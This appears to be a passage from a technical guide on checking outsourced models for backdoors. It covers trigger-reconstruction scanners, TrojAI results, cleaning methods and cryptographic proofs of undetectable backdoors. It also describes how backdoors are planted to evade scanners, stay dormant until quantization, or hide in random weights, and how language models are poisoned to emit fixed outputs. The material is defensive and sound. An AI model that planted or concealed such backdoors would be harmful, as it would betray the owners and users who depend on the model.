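When the weights arrive, the owner can run a scanner, a program that scores how likely a finished model is to contain a backdoor. A scanner needs no records from the trainer, so it also works for an owner who downloaded the model or did not require replay in the contract. Cleaning changes the weights to disable a backdoor, ideally without reducing the model's accuracy. Some cleaning methods need a reconstructed trigger, but the owner can apply others without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor.

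### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed searching for the trigger. Making a clean model label any picture as an empty scene normally requires altering a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that class. The scanner therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

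1. The owner supplies ordinary pictures $x$ and picks a class $k$.
2. The scanner creates a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern $\delta$ to put there. The altered picture is $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
3. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ step by step to minimise $\ell(F_\theta(x'), k) + \lambda \lVert m \odot \delta \rVert_1$. The first term pushes every picture into class $k$. The second adds up the size of the patch and keeps it small.
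4. It records the final size $s_k$ and repeats the search for every other class.
5. It flags any class whose patch is far smaller than the rest.

Suppose the ten searches on the camera's model give sizes of 22, 92, 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100.5. The distances from it, in ascending order, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 78.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 5. The anomaly index of the smallest patch is

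$$\frac{|22 - 100.5|}{1.4826 \times 5} = \frac{78.5}{7.413} \approx 10.6.$$

The factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation for values that follow a normal curve. The usual threshold is 2, so the scanner flags this class. The largest patch, at 110, has an index of only 1.3, and an unusually large patch wouldn't be suspicious anyway. The scanner uses medians because the outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation, which would place the same patch only 2.8 standard deviations from the centre.

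A clean model can exceed a threshold of 2 by chance. If its ten sizes were independent and followed a normal curve, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the centre, and the chance that at least one did would be about 21%. An owner should therefore first run the scan on a few clean models of the same architecture to learn what index they produce.

Real results are also less clear-cut than the example. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a backdoor with a white 3-by-3-pixel trigger in two ResNet-18 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse flagged both at full precision. In the CIFAR-10 model, the patch for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, only 24% below the median of 282.1, so the alarm depended on how closely the other nine sizes agreed. Neural Cleanse missed both models after conversion to 8 bits, so it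 makes sense to scan the full-precision file first. Four other defences, run with standard settings, caught neither model. The study tested one attack on one model per dataset and included no clean models to show how often Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm.

Pandey and Ye ran 1,000 steps per class. Ten classes would take 10,000 steps, about an eighth of the 78,000 training steps in the ResNet-20 run described earlier, if the batches are equally large. A model with 1,000 classes would need a million steps. K-Arm, a scanner described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the classes where the patch is small or shrinking fast instead of searching every class to the end. It also picks some classes at random so that it doesn't abandon the right one too early. This cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and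 ABS.

### Stimulating neurons and comparing whole models

ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, tests individual neurons inside the network. It feeds in a picture, sets one neuron's activation to increasingly high values and measures the class scores at each step. Most neurons have a modest effect that depends on the picture. If a neuron pushes the same class to the top whatever the picture shows, ABS flags it as suspicious. It then searches for an input pattern that strongly activates this neuron, puts the pattern on other pictures and counts how many change class.

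Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, reported detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one picture per class. They found that Neural Cleanse needed many more pictures and a small trigger to perform well. ABS requires that one neuron, or a few, carry enough of the backdoor for its effect to show when they are stimulated.

MNTD (meta neural Trojan detection) uses a trained classifier to detect backdoored models, without searching for a trigger. The defender trains many models for the same task, some clean and some with various kinds of backdoors. The defender then feeds them all the same query pictures, records their scores, and trains the classifier to tell from the scores which models have a backdoor. Training also adjusts the query pictures to make the two groups easier to separate. To scan the delivered model, the defender feeds it those pictures and runs the classifier on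 its scores. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) used a similar idea and separated the two groups almost perfectly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and slightly less well on traffic signs. Related scanners apply a classifier directly to statistics of the model's weights.

| Scanner | Access to the delivered model | Trusted data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, to calculate gradients | A set of ordinary pictures | One search per class |
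| ABS | Weights and the activations of single neurons | One picture per class | A test of each neuron, then a search for each suspicious one |
| MNTD | Only its scores for chosen pictures | Enough to train the comparison models | Training of many models, then almost nothing per scan |

The last row is a problem for an owner who outsourced training because he lacks a training cluster. The number of comparison models also matters. Reese and colleagues report that the accuracy of another scanner of this general type grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. MNTD makes more sense for a testing laboratory that scans many models for the same task than for a camera maker with one model.

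Scanning weight statistics is easier when the trainer started from a published network. The defender can then subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from random weights have no such reference and differ from each other in many harmless ways.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest public test of scanners is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. NIST ran the programme's competition. It trained clean and backdoored models, gave some to research teams as examples, and tested the teams' scanners on others that they couldn't see. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

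Their main measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An owner also needs to know how many backdoors a scanner would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate, which the AUC doesn't determine. The last column of the table estimates this, assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width. The AUC figures are the best that the final report lists for trigger reconstruction in each round.

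| Models scanned | Round | Best AUC | Estimated share of backdoors caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 | 60% |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 67% |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 45% |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 67% |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | Nearly all |

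The scores for image classifiers didn't improve from round to round, partly because the models and triggers became more varied. The scores are respectable, but the teams had advantages that a camera maker lacks. They usually had example models from the same round, labeled as clean or backdoored, and could submit a new version about twice a day. When the test team ran scanners from one image round on models from two others, many did much worse. The scanners still performed well on models with a different architecture or dataset. A different learning rate, number of epochs or type of trigger hurt their performance far more, and of these three, an owner knows least about the trigger.

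Speed was a serious obstacle to scanning object detectors, because they find several objects in one picture and so give the scanner many more possibilities to search. NIST allowed 10 minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and ABS, adapted to this task, took about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. On 594 models it reached an accuracy of 0.94, against 0.61 for the adapted image scanners.

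### Backdoors that scanners miss

Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is small and looks the same every time. Reese and colleagues warn that it works poorly when triggers vary, when one class has several triggers, or when the trigger pattern resembles ordinary features of the data.

An attacker who knows which scanner the owner uses can prepare for it. Hong and colleagues adapted their hand-edited models to evade Neural Cleanse on handwritten digit recognition, the task on which the scanner had originally done best. Neural Cleanse then detected at most 10% of the models, while the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. When the researchers accepted an attack success rate of 93%, the scanner detected none.

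Scanners can miss a backdoor designed to stay inactive until the model is quantized. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD all missed such a backdoor in the full-precision file, where even the correct trigger had no effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors that work only some of the time also escape scanners. An attacker at an outdoor camera could accept a sticker that works three times in ten, because he can come back. In one TrojAI round, the test team ran every submitted scanner on question-answering models with weak backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the measure of attack success. The median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. Results varied much more on twelve language models whose triggers had missed the round's 95% success requirement. One of the four scanners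 that had scored a perfect 1.00 on the original models fell to roughly the level of guessing.

A backdoor triggered by a physical object in front of a camera may be easier to detect than one triggered by a change to a digital file. A team at Indiana University analysed how far a backdoored model's behaviour departs from a clean model's, since a larger departure is easier to detect. One factor is the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, including inputs with slightly altered triggers. A sticker on a jacket has to work at different distances, at different angles and in poor light, so its backdoor has to respond to a wide range of inputs. This argument is theoretical, though, and does not justify less caution.

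### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one delivered model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. In 100,000 models there are 100 with a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

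More than 98% of the alarms are false, even though this scanner is better than the scanners in most TrojAI image rounds. Its AUC would be about 0.98 under the same assumption of two normal curves.

Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Whatever the starting estimate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If the owner already had reason to suspect the trainer, say because a replayed step didn't match, he might start at one in ten, and the same alarm would raise the probability to 67%. If the scanner raises no alarm, the odds are divided by 9.5, so a probability of one in 1,000 falls to about one in 9,500. That is useful, but it assumes the attacker hasn't prepared for the scanner.

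A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If both scanners had the same error rates and were completely independent, which real scanners are not, a second alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1.8% to about 25%. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains didn't always carry over to new models.

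Scanners make the same mistakes partly because clean models also contain shortcuts. A network trained on pictures in which cows nearly always stand on grass may learn to label grass as "cow". The camera's classifier might learn to label a leash as "dog", and a scanner that searches for a small patch that makes the classifier label every picture "dog" may simply find something like a leash. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural Trojans.

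Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, tries to distinguish planted backdoors from triggers that exaggerate a class's natural features. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between two classes to make the model mistake each class for the other. Then it checks which neurons the reconstructed trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably an exaggerated feature of the target class. If the trigger works through other neurons, it remains suspicious. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

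An owner shouldn't ignore a natural Trojan just because the trainer didn't plant it. If a printed leash makes the camera report every burglar as a dog, it hardly matters to the customer whether anyone planned the flaw.

### Scanning language models

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in text because a program can't change a word slightly and see whether the result improves. PICCOLO instead represents the unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. It reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers and similar models from three TrojAI rounds. About half of the models were backdoored, and many are small enough for a phone.

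BAIT scans models that generate text, searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A poisoned model learns the attacker's fixed sentence so thoroughly that each word strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each possible first word and follows the most likely continuations. If one sequence stays almost certain regardless of the prompt, the model probably has a backdoor. BAIT needs access to the model's outputs but not its weights.

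BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its designers' tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from trigger search. It also scored 1.00 in the TrojAI round for language models. The open models in these tests had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, somewhat more than a flagship phone can run, but the method does not depend on that size.

These scores seem to conflict with the final report's own summary, which calls large language models an unsolved security problem and considers traditional detection obsolete for them. Most of the difference comes from the tests, whose backdoors produced the kind of fixed sentence that BAIT looks for. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, or that reacts to a topic instead of a phrase, needn't repeat any particular words. For an owner who puts a language model on a phone, a clean result is therefore evidence against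 crude backdoors only.

### Cleaning without a diagnosis

Since a scanner can miss a backdoor, an owner might prefer to clean every model as a precaution. TrojAI scored such attempts by what it calls fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

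where ASR is the attack success rate. If cleaning reduces attack success on the camera from 99% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. That sounds good, but the attacker still gets past the camera one time in ten and the owner has lost five points of accuracy.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures is the simplest method, but it often leaves the backdoor in place. In the digit experiment, for example, the weights on the corner pixel don't affect the answers on clean pictures, so reducing the loss doesn't require changing them.

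In fine-pruning, the owner runs clean pictures through the network, removes the neurons or filters that stay nearly inactive, and fine-tunes what is left to recover the lost accuracy. If the backdoor relies on parts of the network that clean pictures don't activate, pruning should remove it.

Hong and colleagues tested both methods on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned for five epochs and fine-pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. Each cell gives two attack success rates, the first for a backdoor planted by poisoning and the second for one edited into the weights by hand.

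| Trigger | Before cleaning | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99% / 99% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 90% |
| Checkerboard | 98% / 97% | 82% / 88% | 93% / 84% |
| Random pattern | 99% / 96% | 85% / 89% | 96% / 82% |
| Watermark | 100% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 98% / 81% |

None of these models is safe to use. Fine-pruning failed even against the poisoned backdoors, which weren't designed to resist it. The hand-edited backdoors were designed to survive pruning, yet their success rates fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 5 for the poisoned ones. On photographs of house numbers, the hand-edited backdoors survived better. After fine-pruning, two poisoned backdoors succeeded 69% and 80% of the time, while their hand-edited counterparts succeeded 96% and 89% of the time.

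The fine-tuning also used the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 correctly labelled pictures. The camera maker has kept back the same number in total, so if he uses them all for cleaning, he has none left to test the cleaned model.

Heavier pruning removes more of the backdoor but also does more damage to the model. In a TrojAI round on cleaning image classifiers in June 2024, a simple weight-pruning method reduced attack success to 24%. Clean accuracy fell to 71% in the backdoored models and to 51% in the models that had no backdoor. An owner who expects 999 of every 1,000 models to be clean would do far more harm than good by pruning them all this way.

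Other methods aim to disturb the network more selectively:

- In attention distillation, a teacher network guides the fine-tuning of the suspect model. The suspect model learns to concentrate on the same parts of each clean picture as the teacher, which weakens its response to the trigger. Reese and colleagues cite work that needed only 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10.
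- Selective amnesia, or SEAM, first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both the ordinary task and the backdoor. It then teaches the ordinary task again from a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Since the trigger never appears in that set, the backdoor should stay forgotten.
- ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, highly symmetric set of weights and fine-tunes the remaining layers around it. The clean pictures needn't come from the original training set.

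The best result in the June 2024 round came from PSMA, a second network that corrects the classifier's internal activations as it runs. Attack success fell to 7%, while clean accuracy was 96% in backdoored models and 98% in clean ones. Reese and colleagues report its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. But PSMA was trained on 288 other traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and used 300 clean reference pictures. The camera would also have to run the second network on every photograph, so PSMA suits a server far better than a battery-powered device.

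Cleaning is much less effective for language models. In a TrojAI round on this problem, the leading entry in December 2024 had a fidelity of about 0.52, and the trigger still worked on its cleaned models about 66% of the time.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If a scanner has reconstructed a trigger, the owner can add it to some clean pictures, keep their correct labels and train the model on them together with ordinary pictures. The training data then includes people with the sticker who are labelled as people, so training changes the weights that respond to the sticker. This avoids the main weakness of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures alone, which can leave those weights unchanged.

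The reported results are far better. DBS, a scanner for text models, reconstructed triggers that its designers used to cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. FeatureRE, which looks for traces of the trigger inside the network as well as in the image, cut attack success on image models to 0.26% while preserving accuracy on clean images.

Both figures depend on a good reconstruction. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 93%, so some backdoors are never cleaned, and a model may have a second trigger that the scanner didn't find. Reese and colleagues conclude that cleaning can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain the cleaned model has no backdoors.

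### An order of work for the camera maker

The checks in earlier sections come first because they cost less and give clearer answers. The owner verifies the signature, loads the weights into his own copy of the architecture and replays whatever the contract allows. TrojAI's scanners weren't meant to find backdoors in the architecture, since a comparison with the published design reveals those more easily. Then he can proceed as follows:

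1. He divides his 10,000 photographs in half and uses one half only for the final accuracy test. This widens the interval around a score of 95% from ±0.43 to ±0.60 points, but a model will score too well on photographs that he used to clean it.
2. He scans the full-precision model for every class and does the same with two or three clean models of the same architecture. Publicly available ones will do if he has good reason to trust their source. He sets the alarm threshold above the highest index that they produce.
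3. If one class stands out, he puts the reconstructed trigger on fresh photographs and measures how often it works. He also tries a random patch of the same size for comparison.
4. He runs a scanner of a different type, such as ABS, and checks whether the trigger resembles a normal feature of the target class.
5. If the trigger still looks suspicious, he asks the trainer for more replay, especially of the end of the run. At 3% to 30% of the training cost in recent designs, this is cheaper than a new model.

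The decision depends on what these steps turn up.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| No alarm, and the records and replayed steps match | Accept for conversion and further tests |
| A trigger that works on fresh photographs but resembles the target class, from a run that otherwise checks out | Clean by unlearning the trigger, then test again |
| A trigger that works on most fresh photographs and resembles nothing in the target class | Reject |
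| Any alarm, together with a failed replay or missing records | Reject |
| An alarm that the owner can't explain, from a trainer he can't check | Reject if a backdoor would cost more than about 57 times as much as a new model; otherwise clean |

The figure of 57 comes from the base-rate example, in which a flagged model has a 1.8% chance of containing a backdoor. Replacing the model is worthwhile if 1.8% of the possible loss exceeds the price of a replacement, so the loss must be about 57 times that price. An owner with other grounds for suspicion should use a higher probability, which lowers the multiple. For example, a probability of 67% lowers it to 1.5.

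A cleaned model must pass three tests before the owner accepts it. Its accuracy on the untouched photographs must still reach $a^*$, both overall and for the class "person". The reconstructed trigger must work no more often than a random patch. A new scan must find no other class that stands out. If the model fails any test, the owner should reject it instead of cleaning it again, because each further round reuses the same photographs, which makes a good score less informative.

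An owner who rejects a model because of a planted trigger shouldn't ask the same trainer to repair it, because a dishonest trainer would learn from the complaint which trigger the scanner had found. An honest trainer who was hacked, however, can start again from a copy saved before the intrusion, once he knows when it happened.

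## Theorems on backdoors that inspection cannot find

The best scanners for image classifiers still miss many backdoors. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can find every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Each proof covers only models built in a particular way, so owners have to check whether it applies to theirs.

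### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a backdoor as two programs. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly changed input that the model puts in a different class.

Suppose someone gives a testing program $A$ either an honestly trained model $h$ or a backdoored model $\tilde h$, and $A$ outputs 1 if it classifies the model as backdoored. Its advantage is

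$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|.$$

A tester's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. If both kinds of model are equally likely, a tester with an advantage of 0.2 is right 60% of the time.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of this parameter, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the parameter. A tester with unlimited computing power might still detect the backdoor, for example by trying every key.

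Statistical undetectability is stronger because it also covers testers with unlimited computing power. It requires the honest and backdoored training procedures to produce almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any tester can have.

The definitions also depend on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only run inputs through the model and read its answers, while a white-box tester sees the architecture and all the weights. The white-box results matter most to the camera maker, who has the weights.

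A model with an undetectable backdoor always passes the accuracy test. If it were noticeably less accurate than an honestly trained model, measuring its accuracy would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction can put a backdoor in any classifier. They first describe a simplified version, in which the attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The attacker then adds a part to the network that computes whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values and compares the results with the secret bits. If all $n$ match, this part overrides the network's answer. With $n = 128$, the chance that an ordinary input matches is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at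 most one number in each group.

Anyone who reads the weights of this version can find the secret bits and use the backdoor. The full construction therefore uses a digital signature. The attacker keeps the private key, which produces signatures, and puts only the public key, which verifies them, in the network. The network treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the class that the attacker encoded in the message.

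The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to all the weights. Reconstructing a trigger, as Neural Cleanse tries to do, would amount to forging a signature. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

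However, the guarantee of undetectability is only black-box. An owner who examines the network may well notice the added part that checks signatures, even though he can't activate it. If he loads the weights into his own copy of the architecture, the added part won't fit. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build the check into a large network with little overhead, but they don't prove that this would hide it.

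Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor that inspection cannot find. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so fine-tuning changes nothing. An owner would probably notice this, because fine-tuning an ordinary network changes its weights at least slightly.

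### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

The other main construction in the 2022 paper is undetectable even to a white-box tester. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

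An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same, but in which every product $g_i \cdot k$ with a secret vector $k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer.

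The trainer otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. If nobody can efficiently find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points, then no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It assumes that finding a sparse pattern planted in random data is hard.

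Both versions need a single hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training that adjusts those weights. The Fourier version is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input and its backdoored version can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

The secret key may give an attacker little advantage. Ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. The 2022 paper argues that its backdoor needs much smaller changes. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

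### A planted blind spot in a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in July 2026. Their theorem applies to models of the form $F(x) = g(Ax)$ under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of random normal numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes $A$.
- The remaining layers, $g$, don't stretch or shrink distances too much. For some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $\alpha\lVert u-v\rVert \leq \lVert g(u)-g(v)\rVert \leq \beta\lVert u-v\rVert$ for all $u$ and $v$.
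- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer first picks a random vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. He then draws each row of $A$ from the normal distribution, on the condition that its product with $z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so $F(x+z) \approx F(x)$. The trainer can change every pixel of a picture by adding $z$, and the model's output barely moves. Most backdoors do the opposite and turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. This one would not help an intruder turn "person" into "empty scene".

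Planting $z$ leaves little trace because there are $2^n$ such vectors and an honest random matrix already maps many of them close to zero, so honest models have the same weakness. Under the lattice assumption, nobody can efficiently find one of these vectors from the matrix alone, but the trainer knows one because he chose it before generating the matrix.

The theorem bounds the total variation distance by roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. It also gives a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, which measures how much closer together the trainer can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the strength is at least

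$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,(\beta/\alpha)}.$$

The distance is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that sums the squares of the entries in $A$. The sum averages $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $m$ less for a backdoored one. They prove that no test can do much better.

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, with $n = 784$ pixels and $m = 256$. In a model of this size without a backdoor, the sum of squares averages 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. Planting a backdoor lowers the average by about 256, so the test is right about 58% of the time, which is weak evidence about one model but much more than a negligible advantage.

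For the same dimensions, the strength formula gives only about 0.02, even if $\beta/\alpha = 1$. A backdoor is useful only if its strength exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful one at this size. In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the planted vector produced an output of length $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable, though they consider it plausible that no efficient test could find them.

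The Fashion-MNIST model produced embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar pictures close together. A simple classifier trained on these embeddings was about 89% accurate. A model that directly outputs ten class scores would break the second condition, because reducing many values to ten reduces some distances to zero.

### What an attacker cannot hide through labels

All these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls only the labels can't get the same kind of protection.

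Let $V$ be the rule that determines whether an input contains the trigger. Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if $V$ affects it only through the labels of the training examples. The attacker may choose the kind of examples and may run the training, but the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The training examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

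The argument has four steps:

1. A successful backdoor activates on nearly all inputs with the trigger and on almost no others.
2. Anyone with the model can efficiently check whether the backdoor activates on a given input. The model is therefore a good predictor of $V$.
3. The training procedure produced this predictor from labelled examples, without any other information about $V$. In other words, it learned $V$.
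4. The procedure is public, apart from $V$. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it himself and expect an equally good predictor.

An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Training is itself an efficient program, so it can't learn a rule that no efficient program can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the input, and a key in the weights got there through the labels.

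The fourth step is the hardest for an owner to satisfy because it requires inputs correctly labeled as having or lacking the trigger. A camera maker who has never seen the attack has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide these inputs, and suggests red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or an investigation after an incident. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not noticing or removing a backdoor.

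Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to print a fixed sentence when an input satisfied a rule, and the defender trained another copy of the same base model to recognise the rule. Two of the five rules applied to sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the other three came from published attacks. The table gives results with 10,000 triggered training examples. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The attacker's figure averages the model's accuracy on triggered and ordinary inputs.

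| Rule for the trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with 16 secret weights, reduced modulo 1,024, is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples for the secret sum, but that accuracy didn't carry over to new inputs. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails on this rule.

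In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. The defender used PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model responded to them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With ten, most runs failed to reduce the error to 5% within 10,000 examples. Triggers that are hard to find can therefore protect a backdoor even when its rule is easy to learn.

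The theorem limits an attacker who can only mislabel pictures in the camera maker's collection, but not a trainer who does more. Kaneko lists the remaining options: random numbers, direct changes to the weights, training inputs optimised against a secret, and an outside service that the model consults when it runs. A dishonest trainer controls at least the first three.

### Taking the random numbers out of the trainer's hands

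The random-features backdoors and the planted blind spot both depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers, so the owner has to control how those numbers are generated. Testing the numbers afterwards is not a reliable defence, because no efficient test can detect the 2022 backdoors, even when the tester sees the numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the owner supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were sampled correctly, or that several parties generate them together. In a simple joint procedure, the owner and the trainer each commit to a random string, then reveal both strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one party chose its string at random and kept it secret until both had committed.

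The camera maker can send a seed and name a standard program that turns it into all the random numbers the training run needs. This takes almost no effort. If the first layer stays fixed during training, he can regenerate that layer from the seed and compare it with the delivered weights. If training changes every layer, he has to replay the run to check that it started from those numbers.

A seed alone won't stop a trainer from editing the finished weights. It also offers less protection if the owner relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it for future work.

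### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to neutralise a backdoor that he can't detect. One method is smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this prevents small changes to an input from having a large effect, whatever the model. The averaged answers also stay nearly as accurate as the original ones if the true answers and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough. The owner has to know how large a change the attacker can make. Blocking a large change, such as a sticker on a jacket, takes more noise, which reduces accuracy.

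In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of smoothing. Smoothing queries the model on inputs close to the one the attacker chose, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's outputs on all of those inputs without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. Their method queries the model on randomly chosen inputs elsewhere and computes the answer from its outputs on those.

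Suppose the correct rule is $y = 2x + 1$, and the attacker has made the model answer 50 at $x = 3$. The owner queries the model at two random points, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The line through these results gives the correct answer, 7, at $x = 3$. The owner repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median, so a few wrong answers don't change the result. When the input has many variables, the method chooses two points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point on its own has the same distribution as ordinary inputs. An accuracy test on ordinary inputs therefore measures how often the model is right at such points.

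The guarantee holds even for an untrusted model if its measured accuracy is good, but it requires strong assumptions about the task. Here $n$ is the number of input values.

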